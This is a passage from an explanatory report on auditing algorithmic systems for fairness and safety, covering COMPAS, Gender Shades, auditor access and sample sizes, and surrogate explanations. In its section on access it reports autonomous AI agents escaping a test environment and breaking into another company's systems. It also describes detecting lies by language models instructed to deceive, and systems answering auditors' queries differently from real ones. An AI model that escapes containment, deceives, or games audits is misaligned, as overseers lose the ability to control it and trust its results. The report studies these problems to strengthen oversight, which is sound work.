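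Comparing these models directly would be misleading, because one may be more accurate and another fairer. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group cut-offs that maximized its accuracy, regardless of fairness. This shows how good its underlying scores are. They then took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, adjusted its cut-offs to meet every level of equalized odds from loose to strict, and compared the results with all the other models on new data.

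In all 11 tests, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Cruz and Hardt think earlier studies found otherwise because some required exact equality from post-processing while allowing other methods a small gap, and some gave the other methods a better model to start from.

Fairness methods applied during training may still be useful. In three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, a model trained with one of these methods produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt infer that such methods can help by making the scores more accurate, possibly because they use more computing power. The practical advice is therefore to take the most accurate model available, however it was trained, and then set the cut-offs.

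Hardt co-invented the method that performed best, which is a reason for caution, although the code and detailed results are public. The experiment covered only tabular data and equalized odds, and it assumed access to scores. Models are most likely to produce nearly ideal scores on large tabular datasets, so Woodworth and colleagues' objection may still apply to images and text. It applies most strongly to a vendor's product that returns only yes or no. In the hiring example, the correction lowered accuracy by about five percentage points with decisions alone and about one with scores, so an employer who expects to need a correction should insist on seeing the scores before signing the contract.

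A later comparison, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), supports post-processing less fully. It found that training for fairness could give higher accuracy, but in most cases could not make the results as fair as post-processing could. Unlike Cruz and Hardt's experiment, it included COMPAS, which they had left out because of faults in the data, and tasks with more than two possible outcomes, where post-processing had its clearest advantage in fairness. It also found that calibrating a model's scores before correcting them produced fairer results.

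## The view that audits should be independent investigations

An employer will correct a hiring system only if someone has found a fault in it and the employer has a reason to act. Some researchers doubt that an auditor hired by the employer will find the fault or be free to report it. They model audits on investigative journalism and field experiments rather than accountancy, and they want outsiders to choose what to examine and to publish the results.

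*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces this meaning of "audit" to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development tested landlords for racial discrimination. In a typical modern version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names that suggest different races and count the replies. The employers don't commission the test or know about it.

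Sandvig and colleagues' main example is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the list, and the company began ranking its own flights higher. Travel agents and competitors complained that the top result was often a longer and more expensive American flight. The company's president then told Congress that American had built the system to gain this advantage. An auditor hired by American to check that SABRE worked as intended could truthfully have certified it, because the company intended the bias.

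### Why it matters who chooses the auditor

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji and co-authors, cites cases from audits in other fields in which auditors were compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them, and others in which companies used non-disclosure agreements to conceal findings.

An employer's choice of auditor can bias the result even when every auditor is honest. Suppose half of competent auditors would pass the hiring system and half would fail it, depending on which fairness measure they prefer. An employer who sounds out three auditors has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of finding at least one who would pass it. If the employer can also keep unfavourable reports confidential, the public will see mostly passes.

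What an audit reports also depends on its brief. An employer could ask an auditor to examine precision alone, and the auditor would correctly report 0.80 in both groups without mentioning the impact ratio of 0.60.

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane and colleagues review audit practice inside and outside universities. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), they warn of "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable without being so. Loose terminology makes this easier. In introducing *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022), the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and campaign group founded by Joy Buolamwini, says that audits have become popular but remain poorly defined.

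*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies commercial audits, including those by the "big four" accounting firms, as second-party audits because the auditor works under contract to the developer. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expects traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital to shape much of the field. Both points are reasons to want some auditors whose income doesn't depend on the companies they examine, though neither proves that commercial auditors reach the wrong conclusions.

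### How outsiders investigate

Sandvig and colleagues describe five audit designs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later proposed a similar list for regulators, which added tests run through a platform's interface for software developers. The table shows how Sandvig and colleagues' five designs, and the closely related matched-input test, would apply to a job site that may be showing women fewer well-paid jobs.

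| Design | What the investigators do | What it can show | Can it establish cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Obtain the program and look for rules that use sex or a stand-in for it | An explicit rule | Rarely by reading alone; yes, if they also run the code on controlled inputs |
| User survey | Ask men and women what they see, or record their screens with their consent | What real users experience | No, because men and women may search differently |
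| Scraping | Have a program request and save thousands of pages | What the site displays, on a large scale | Usually not, because nothing varies at random |
| Scripted fake accounts | Create accounts with the same history, assign each a sex at random and compare the adverts | How the site responds to a stated characteristic | Yes |
| Crowdsourcing | Recruit many people to run set searches and send in the results | Patterns across places and users | Only if the investigators control what differs between testers |
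| Matched inputs | Submit the same application twice, changing one attribute | The effect of that attribute on each decision | Yes, for that attribute |

Sandvig and colleagues doubt that code review would often work, though it sounds like the most thorough design. A discriminatory program is unlikely to contain a line that mentions race, and its behaviour may depend on the data it receives. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what the code did, and some resorted to running it with data to find out.

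Surveys are weak in a different way, because people misremember and misreport what they did. Screen recordings avoid this, but investigators still need a sample with enough people from each group, and few people will share their medical or financial searches.

Sandvig and colleagues consider crowdsourcing the most promising of their five audit designs. Paid human testers are less likely than a script to break a platform's rules on automated use, and they can still pose as other people. Investigators who want to establish cause can therefore randomly assign the characteristics that testers pretend to have.

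Matched inputs also need fewer cases than a comparison of separate groups. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 applications and submits each one under a name typical of group A and again under a name typical of group B:

| | Selected with group B name | Rejected with group B name |
|---|---|---|
| Selected with group A name | 380 | 40 |
| Rejected with group A name | 10 | 570 |

The system selects 42% of the applications under group A names and 39% under group B names. If names had no effect, the 50 applications with differing results should split roughly evenly, give or take 3.5. The actual split of 40 to 10 is more than four standard errors from even. If the auditor had instead sent 1,000 different applications under each type of name and found the same rates, the gap would have been only 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily explain. (Some systems give varying answers to identical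 inputs, so the auditor should also resubmit unchanged copies to measure that variation.)

The two versions of the application differ only in the name, so if the system ignores names but penalises career breaks, this test will show no effect, even though the impact ratio among real applicants is 0.60. An auditor therefore also needs to compare real groups or vary the career breaks.

### COMPAS and the choice of measure

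In the best-known outside audit, published in 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined the errors made by COMPAS, a score for defendants' risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, had already compared how well the score ranked defendants of each race and found similar results, 67% for Black defendants and 69% for white ones.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists used Florida's open-records law to obtain scores from Broward County for 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and checked who had committed a new offence within two years, as measured by arrests and charges. They treated scores of 5 to 10 as "higher risk". The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

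| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Unlike in hiring, a false positive in a risk rating harms the person being rated, so the differences in both error rates disadvantaged Black defendants. Some critics thought the cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found that the error rates were still clearly unequal when only scores above 7 counted as high risk.

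Northpointe, now called Equivant, rejected the finding. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the journalists' statistics ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending, and that the scores are equally accurate for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

ProPublica replied that Northpointe was taking the point of view of a judge, who wants to know how far to trust a high score. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being rated higher risk anyway. The two questions are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's reply does so when it describes 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS misclassified. That share was 37% (805 of 2,174), compared with 41% for white defendants. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45%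 were rated higher risk.

Chouldechova's identity can be used to estimate how much of the gap the different reoffending rates can explain. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rates would still have differed by 15 to 17 percentage points, depending on which group's figures are used for both. The actual gap was 21 points. Northpointe was therefore right that, given equal precision, most of the gap follows from the reoffending rates. This calculation doesn't show that equal precision is the right goal, or that arrests measure crime equally well in both groups.

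The journalists had also made a mistake with the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the two-year data included people scored after 1 April 2014 only if they had reoffended, although ProPublica could not have followed anyone scored that late for two years. Removing these 998 people lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. It also lowers precision, from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white ones, so both sides had overstated how often a higher-risk label was right. The false positive rates stay exactly the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

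### Gender Shades and whether publicity works

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Two existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so good average results could hide failures on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified the members' skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

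| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper labels these figures as one minus precision, but they add up to the overall error only as shares of each group misclassified.)

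Checking sex and skin type separately would have understated the problem. Microsoft's software misclassified 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

The portraits also differed in lighting, pose and resolution, so they were not matched inputs. To see whether photo quality explained the gaps, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent quality and a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't isolate skin colour as the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the software may have been trained on too few examples of facial shapes or styles of appearance that are more common among darker-skinned people.

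In August 2018, about 15 months after the first test, Raji and Buolamwini repeated it on the same portraits (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions. Microsoft's gap between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, Face++'s from 33.7 to 3.6, and IBM's from 34.4 to 16.7. Amazon's and Kairos's systems, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

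The timing and pattern of the improvements favour publicity as an explanation. All three companies named in the audit updated their software within seven months of receiving or seeing the results, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. (Lighter-skinned men improved least, but they had almost no errors left to remove.) The researchers had not given the companies the test portraits, so the companies are less likely to have merely tuned their software to the test. However, Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, so those two may have been improving as well.

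### Matched applications and language models

Language models suit matched-input tests well because it is easy to change a name or a degree in a CV. Hoffmann and colleagues extended the idea in their audit of Gemini 2.0 Flash by varying many characteristics independently, and found that candidates' names had almost no average effect. This is good evidence that names as such hardly mattered in that setting, but it doesn't establish that the model would select equal shares of real freelancers from each group, because the groups may differ in experience or platform history.

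The audit complicates the view that auditors should be outsiders, since Hoffmann and colleagues work for Malt, the marketplace that used the model. They still reported the small disadvantage they found for otherwise ideal candidates with Arabic names. Staff can evidently run a rigorous audit and publish unwelcome details, but readers can't know how many other companies ran similar tests and didn't publish the results.

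An outsider could copy the design with invented profiles and a subscription to the same model. It would be harder to reproduce a particular recruiter's instructions to the model and the other steps in the recruiter's selection process.

### The case for auditors on the inside

Supporters of professional assurance reply that outside investigators get too little information. ProPublica could calculate error rates only because a public body held the scores and was legally required to release them. A private employer has no such duty, and without access to the applicants' records an investigator may not learn the selection rates. Someone who can only send queries to a system also can't confirm that the same version makes the real decisions, or find out what tests the company ran but chose not to publish.

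Outsiders can't oblige anyone to act, either. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ chose to change their products, while Northpointe defended its scores. Outsiders can also make mistakes with the data they have. ProPublica wrongly included 998 people in its analysis, and when its journalists checked 400 of their matches between scores and criminal records, they found errors in 3.75%. Journalists and academics also gain more from a striking finding than from a clean result, so their published audits may make AI systems in general look worse than they are.

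Limited coverage is another problem with independent audits. Sandvig and colleagues accept that their audits are more like investigations of individual suspects than surveys of an industry. A newspaper might examine one hiring system thoroughly and never look at hundreds of others.

Defenders of outside audits can reasonably reply that errors are easier to find when the data is public. Barenstein found the mistake because ProPublica had published its data. Northpointe missed it when analysing the same data in its own defence, despite its inside knowledge. If a commissioned auditor had made the mistake in a confidential report, it might never have been found. Investigators can also reduce the risk of error before publication, as Buolamwini and Gebru did by sending their results to the three companies seven weeks in advance.

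The objection about powers applies equally to hired auditors, who can refuse a certificate but can't force a client to change its product. Regulators can, and *Can AI be Accountable?* gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data.

### Protecting investigators and assigning auditors

The objection about access is partly about the law. In 2014 one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that automatically collecting data from websites was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Sandvig and colleagues proposed an exception for audits in the public interest. They also wanted scholarly associations to let researchers break a platform's terms of service when the benefits justify it. Finally, they suggested a publicly minded "algorithm observatory" with the money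 and staff to audit platforms routinely.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), making it harder to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. A company can still close investigators' accounts or sue them for breach of contract, so there is still a case for explicit protection. The strongest argument for it is consistency. Society has long allowed researchers to deceive landlords and waste their time to detect discrimination, and a few thousand automated queries burden a large platform far less.

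Another proposal would leave auditors inside the company but stop the company from choosing them. A public oversight body would approve auditors, assign one to each company, set the scope and pay the fee from a levy on the industry. In the earlier example, this would cut the employer's chance of a favourable audit from 87.5% to 50%. But whether a system passed would then depend on which auditor the company happened to be assigned, so the body would also have to decide which fairness measures count. The scheme would be much like the profession that supporters of assurance want, except that auditors would not have to please their clients.

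Assigned auditors would still tend to look for the faults that their standards describe. Before Gender Shades, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested software that guesses sex from faces. Its report compared men with women and used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. An auditor who followed that procedure correctly could have missed the failures on darker-skinned women, which two researchers found because they decided for themselves what to test.

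## How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

Auditors can run only the tests that their access allows, even when they choose the tests themselves. Koshiyama and colleagues sort this access into seven levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the auditor has | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and checklists, but no use of the model | Checking how the company manages risk |
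| 2. Model | Can send invented inputs and see the outputs | Trying to trick the system; estimating which inputs matter |
| 3. Input data | Also the real inputs used in training and validation | Impact ratios; surrogate explanations |
| 4. Outcomes | Also the true outcomes for those cases | Error rates for each group; building a rival model |
| 5. Parameters | Can also change the model's numerical settings | Checking whether small changes alter its fairness |
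| 6. Learning goal | Also knows what the training rewarded | Retraining; measuring what fairness costs in accuracy |
| 7. Full access | Also the type and design of the model | Judging whether the company chose a suitable model |

Koshiyama and colleagues apply the scheme inconsistently. They place New York City's hiring audits at level 4, where the auditor knows true outcomes. But the impact ratio that those audits report requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups, and elsewhere in the article they put this kind of measure at level 3. They may have confused two meanings of "outcome", the system's decision and what later proved true. The mistake matters because an employer could use it to argue that an audit is impossible until somebody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

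Even level 3 gives more access than such an audit requires. An auditor with a table of past decisions and applicants' groups can calculate the ratio without querying the model. This kind of access does not fit a single ranking of levels. ProPublica's journalists, for instance, had real COMPAS scores and records of reoffending, as at level 4, but could not query COMPAS, which level 2 allows. None of the levels specifies whether the auditor knows people's protected attributes, although comparing groups requires them.

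### What a larger sample buys

The number of records matters as much as their type. If the selection rates in two groups are a and b, and the auditor has n people from each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/n]

In the hiring example the rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so the gap is 0.20. The table shows how precisely an auditor could measure this gap with samples of different sizes if each sample had exactly those rates.

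| People per group | Margin for the gap | Range for the gap | Range for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.41 | 0.34 to 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.33 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

With 100 people per group, the auditor can be confident that a gap exists, but not that the system's long-run impact ratio fails the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 per group, the auditor can be confident of both. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

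The size of the smaller group limits how precisely an auditor can measure the gap between groups. With 1,900 people from group A and 100 from group B, the margin of error is 0.09, more than twice the margin with 1,000 from each. Error rates need larger samples than selection rates because they are calculated from only some of the applicants. In a sample of 100 people from each group, about 50 in group A and 40 in group B would be qualified. True positive rates are calculated from only these people, so the gap of 0.20 between the groups' rates would have a margin of error of 0.19.

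These margins account only for chance, not for bias introduced when the employer picks which records to hand over. The employer may also have a reason to hand over few. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that if an auditor presumes a system compliant until the data proves otherwise, less data makes a finding against the employer less likely. In the table, 40 people per group are too few to establish any gap.

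If the presumption were reversed and the employer had to show that the gap was below 0.10, it would want to supply enough data to do so. If its system selected half of each group, that would take about 136 people per group at 95% confidence. New York's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" without stating which presumption applies. Cen and Alur add that a significance test can reject the claim that a system is compliant but can't confirm it, so an auditor who kept collecting data on a fair system until the result was significant might never finish.

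### Whether queries are enough

Most outside audits of advanced AI systems have relied on black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that such audits miss too much. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones will reveal a fault. If a dangerous failure affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random queries have less than a 10% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 queries.

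An auditor with white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internal workings, can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. The auditor can also train the model further to check for harmful abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the company's own test results, which can help trace a fault to its source. An auditor who can only query the model may not be able to tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a separate filter that blocked a dangerous one.

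Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and that it is enough for some audits. They compare it to being able to crash-test a car. Training data and design documents can't replace it, because the same data and design can produce models that behave differently. Queries test the finished model and work on any type of model, so auditors can apply one standard test to many products. Queries also let auditors test situations that have not yet arisen.

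The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities, which are hard to find with random queries. Cen and Alur's main example is New York's hiring law, which concerns selection rates, and an auditor can estimate those from outputs alone. Cen and Alur accept that an auditor cannot learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from queries. In one of their examples, Facebook's ranking formula around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's staff later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula early might have asked the company to justify it.

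Cen and Alur are less convincing when they write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, because a company that recognises an auditor's queries could answer them differently from real ones. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, and Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as future work.

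### Why companies limit access

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some things from auditors. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Training data may contain personal information, and a stolen copy of a model could help a competitor or an attacker. Query access is risky too, because people have used queries to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers.

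Some restrictions go much further than these risks require. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), describes a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

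Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors more access without letting them take a copy of the model. Auditors could run tests through a controlled software interface, or work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap*, outside researchers currently depend on what companies volunteer, which is sometimes only documents.

Companies have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is right for calculating an impact ratio, but it is much too broad as a general rule.

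### Trading access for data and computing

Goyal and colleagues measured how far one resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was, with size standing for computing power. They did this for three audit tasks and ran every combination 64 times.

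The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' selection rates. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, using invented data with five inputs, one of which was the protected attribute. The auditing network had between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap.

| Change | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| More queries, with a moderately large auditing network | 0.04 to 0.10 |
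| A larger auditing network | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Deeper access to the classifier | 0.01 to 0.03 |

This fits the hiring example. A gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. With 1,000 applicants per group, counting decisions would give an average error of about 0.02, so deeper access could improve the estimate only slightly.

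In the second task, the auditor had to detect altered answers. For example, a dishonest vendor might answer an auditor's test application from group B with the system's decision on a similar but stronger application. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, replacing honest answers with the classifier's answer to a similar input that received the opposite decision with similar confidence.

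They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random altered answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. When the detector saw only final decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing it had. Access to the classifier's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the three hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the classifier's calculation, added a further 0.06, almost nothing and 0.05, in order from the layer nearest the output. Detectors with the deepest access therefore reached about 0.69 and were still often wrong.

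The result depends on how carefully the vendor cheats. In a variant of the test, Goyal and colleagues chose the most similar input with the opposite decision, without matching its confidence. These inputs lay close to the cut-off, so the raw score alone exposed nearly all the altered answers. The detectors also judged one answer at a time, whereas a real auditor with no access to the model's internals could resubmit real people's applications and compare the answers with the decisions those people received.

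The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from a dataset in which models instructed to deceive gave wrong answers to questions they otherwise answered correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less.

| | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
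| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A detector with access to one hidden layer and 100 examples did slightly better than one with 30 times as many examples but no access to hidden layers. But the need for access varied between models. Detectors that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

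The detectors also transferred poorly to new kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others. One new test used models that changed their usual answer when a user expressed a harmful intention. The detectors for two of the models did no better than chance on it (0.49 and 0.47). More training examples often made transfer slightly worse, and deeper access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent from many real lies. A high score on known lies is therefore weak evidence that an auditor could catch a model lying for other reasons.

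The first two tasks are simpler than real audits. A commercial hiring system may use hundreds of inputs or free text, and most auditors have more than 100 records. The auditing networks also learned from over a thousand similar classifiers whose true gaps or altered answers were known, and no auditor of a single commercial product would have such examples. The main charts show the best of the 64 runs, so a typical audit would do worse. A better method than those tested, however, might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments support matching an auditor's access to the question under investigation, but their figures can't be used to estimate how many queries a real audit needs.

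### What auditors can learn from imperfect data

Many auditors cannot query the model and do not have complete records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with several kinds of limited data. They trained one model to predict reoffending among about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage among about 222,000 people in New York State. They compared the racial gaps an auditor would find using limited data with those in the full audit data.

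Summary statistics worked well. For each group, the auditor received only four counts, which showed how many positive and negative predictions were right and wrong. Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to the counts using differential privacy, a technique that limits what anyone can learn about a single person, with the amount of noise controlled by a setting called ε. At ε = 0.5, each count is off by two people on average, and the results were reliable even with a sample of 1,000. At ε = 0.05, each count is off by 20 on average, and reliable results required a sample of more than 5,000.

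In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only counts of this kind to examine an algorithm for detecting fraud in childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But counts show gaps only between the groups that somebody chose to count. They can't show which inputs caused a gap, and an auditor who later suspects a problem among older women, for example, has to ask for new counts.

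Synthetic data was much worse. Software generates these artificial records to resemble real ones, so that an auditor can study individual cases without seeing anyone's personal information. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators. Data from one made treatment look equal whether the real gap was small or large, and data from the other three understated the gaps. A company could supply such data in good faith and still hide the problem the auditor was looking for.

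Full records with the model's predictions were reliable if they were complete and numerous enough. Estimates from fewer than about 1,000 people varied widely. When the true difference in the parole data was −0.07, more than 10% of samples of 1,000, and 25% of samples of 500, showed the wrong group at a disadvantage. Under the formula above, chance would produce this error in only about 1% of samples of 1,000. The observed rate is probably higher because Zaccour and colleagues retrained the model for each trial and resampled the data, which adds variation that an auditor of one fixed system would not face.

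Auditors' estimates also became unreliable when they queried the health insurance model with records that lacked even two or three of its less important inputs. Estimates for the parole model, which relied on a few strong inputs, stayed reliable with five to seven of the less important ones missing. Where the real gap was large, missing inputs usually made it look smaller. Auditors often don't know the full list of inputs, so they may not notice that anything is missing.

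Auditors without access to the model or its predictions can try to rebuild it, as the campaign group La Quadrature du Net did in 2023 with a French algorithm for detecting benefit fraud. Zaccour and colleagues found in simulations that this worked about as well as having the real predictions if the auditor had extra data to train the copy. But they assumed that the auditor knew the model's type and training settings, which an uncooperative company is unlikely to reveal.

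### When nobody recorded people's groups

In all these simulations, the auditor also knew each person's race. Employers and insurers often have no record of race, or have it only for people who chose to report it. New York's rules exclude people whose race or sex is unknown from the corresponding comparison, which can distort the result. In the hiring example, if half of group B's rejected applicants had left the question blank and everyone else had answered, group B's selection rate would appear to be 120/260 = 0.46, and the impact ratio would be 0.92 instead of 0.60.

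*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines how missing labels affect audits that compare several corrections and recommend one. The recommendation may change because labels are missing, or only because results vary each time an audit is repeated. The paper therefore argues that readers need a baseline for this variation. An auditor could report how often the recommendation changes between repeated runs with complete labels, and how often it changes when some are missing.

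Another solution is to guess people's groups, for example from their names and postcodes. New York's hiring rules do not allow this, but insurance regulators in New York State and Colorado have been more open to it. Suppose an auditor of the hiring system guesses wrongly for 20% of each group, and the errors are random:

| | Guessed group A | Guessed group B |
|---|---|---|
| Really from group A | 480 | 120 |
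| Really from group B | 80 | 320 |
| Selected | 264 | 156 |
| Apparent selection rate | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12 and the impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.75, because each guessed group includes some people who belong to the other. With a larger sample, the auditor would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. But an auditor who knows the error rates can easily correct the gap. Real members of group A make up 86% of the first column and 27% of the second, a difference of 0.584 before rounding. Dividing the measured gap of 0.117 by this difference gives the true gap of 0.20.

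That correction fails when the errors are related to people's chances of selection. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) argues that errors in guessed race follow geography and income rather than being random. Suppose the 80 members of group B whom the auditor misclassifies live in richer areas, and the system selects half of them and a quarter of the rest of group B. The 120 misclassified members of group A live in poorer areas, and the system selects 30% of them and 55% of the rest of group A. The true selection rates are still 0.50 for group A and 0.30 for group B, but the apparent rates are now 0.54 and 0.26, which overstates the gap. Applying the same correction would raise the gap to 0.48, more than twice the true gap of 0.20.

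*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* suggests statistical methods that allow for these related errors. It also suggests using trusted third parties instead of guessing applicants' groups. A third party could ask applicants for their group, match the answers to the employer's decisions and give the auditor only noisy counts. The employer would not see anyone's answer, but the result would still depend on enough people from each group being willing to respond.

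## Whether surrogate explanations can be relied on as audit evidence

A company that refuses to hand over its decisions may offer the auditor a simple copy of its system instead, with an assurance that the two agree on 92% of cases. Suppose the employer in the hiring example does this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Selected by the system | 300 | 120 |
| Selected by the copy | 280 | 180 |
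| Disagreements | 20 | 60 |
| Fidelity | 96.7% | 85.0% |

The copy rejects 20 people from group A whom the system selected and selects 60 from group B whom the system rejected. It matches the system on the other 920 of the 1,000 applicants, so the 92% figure is accurate. But the copy's selection rates are 0.47 for group A and 0.45 for group B, an impact ratio of 0.96, while the system's impact ratio is 0.60.

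Even a more accurate surrogate could pass the four-fifths rule when the original model fails it. If the surrogate wrongly selected 40 people from group B and made no other mistakes, its fidelity would be 96% and its impact ratio would be exactly 0.80, the minimum needed to pass.

Auditors should therefore report fidelity separately for each group. The 85% for group B is a clear warning here, but a copy can have equal fidelity in both groups and still be misleading. If it wrongly rejected 48 people from group A and wrongly selected 32 from group B, its fidelity would be 92% in both groups and its impact ratio would be 0.90. Auditors can detect this by also splitting each group by the system's decision. The copy would match the system for only 84% of the people the system selected in group A and 89% of those it rejected in group B, but for everyone else in both groups.

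This check is worth running because it shows whether the surrogate's explanation of why people are rejected holds for both groups. An auditor needs the system's decisions to run it, and can calculate the impact ratio directly from those decisions.

### How far honest copies go wrong

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that the amount by which a copy understates the gap in selection rates between two groups equals the difference between its average errors for those groups. The average error is the mean of the copy's output minus the system's, with a selection counted as 1 and a rejection as 0. In the first example, it is −20/600 = −0.033 for group A and 60/400 = +0.15 for group B, so the copy understates the system's 0.20 gap by 0.183.

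They also measured the errors of surrogates not designed to mislead. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, then explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate (an additive model and a small decision tree). The table gives the largest figures for each dataset, in percentage points, excluding SHAP.

| | Passing the bar exam (by race) | High income (by sex) | Death in intensive care (by sex) | Reoffending (by race) |
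|---|---|---|---|---|
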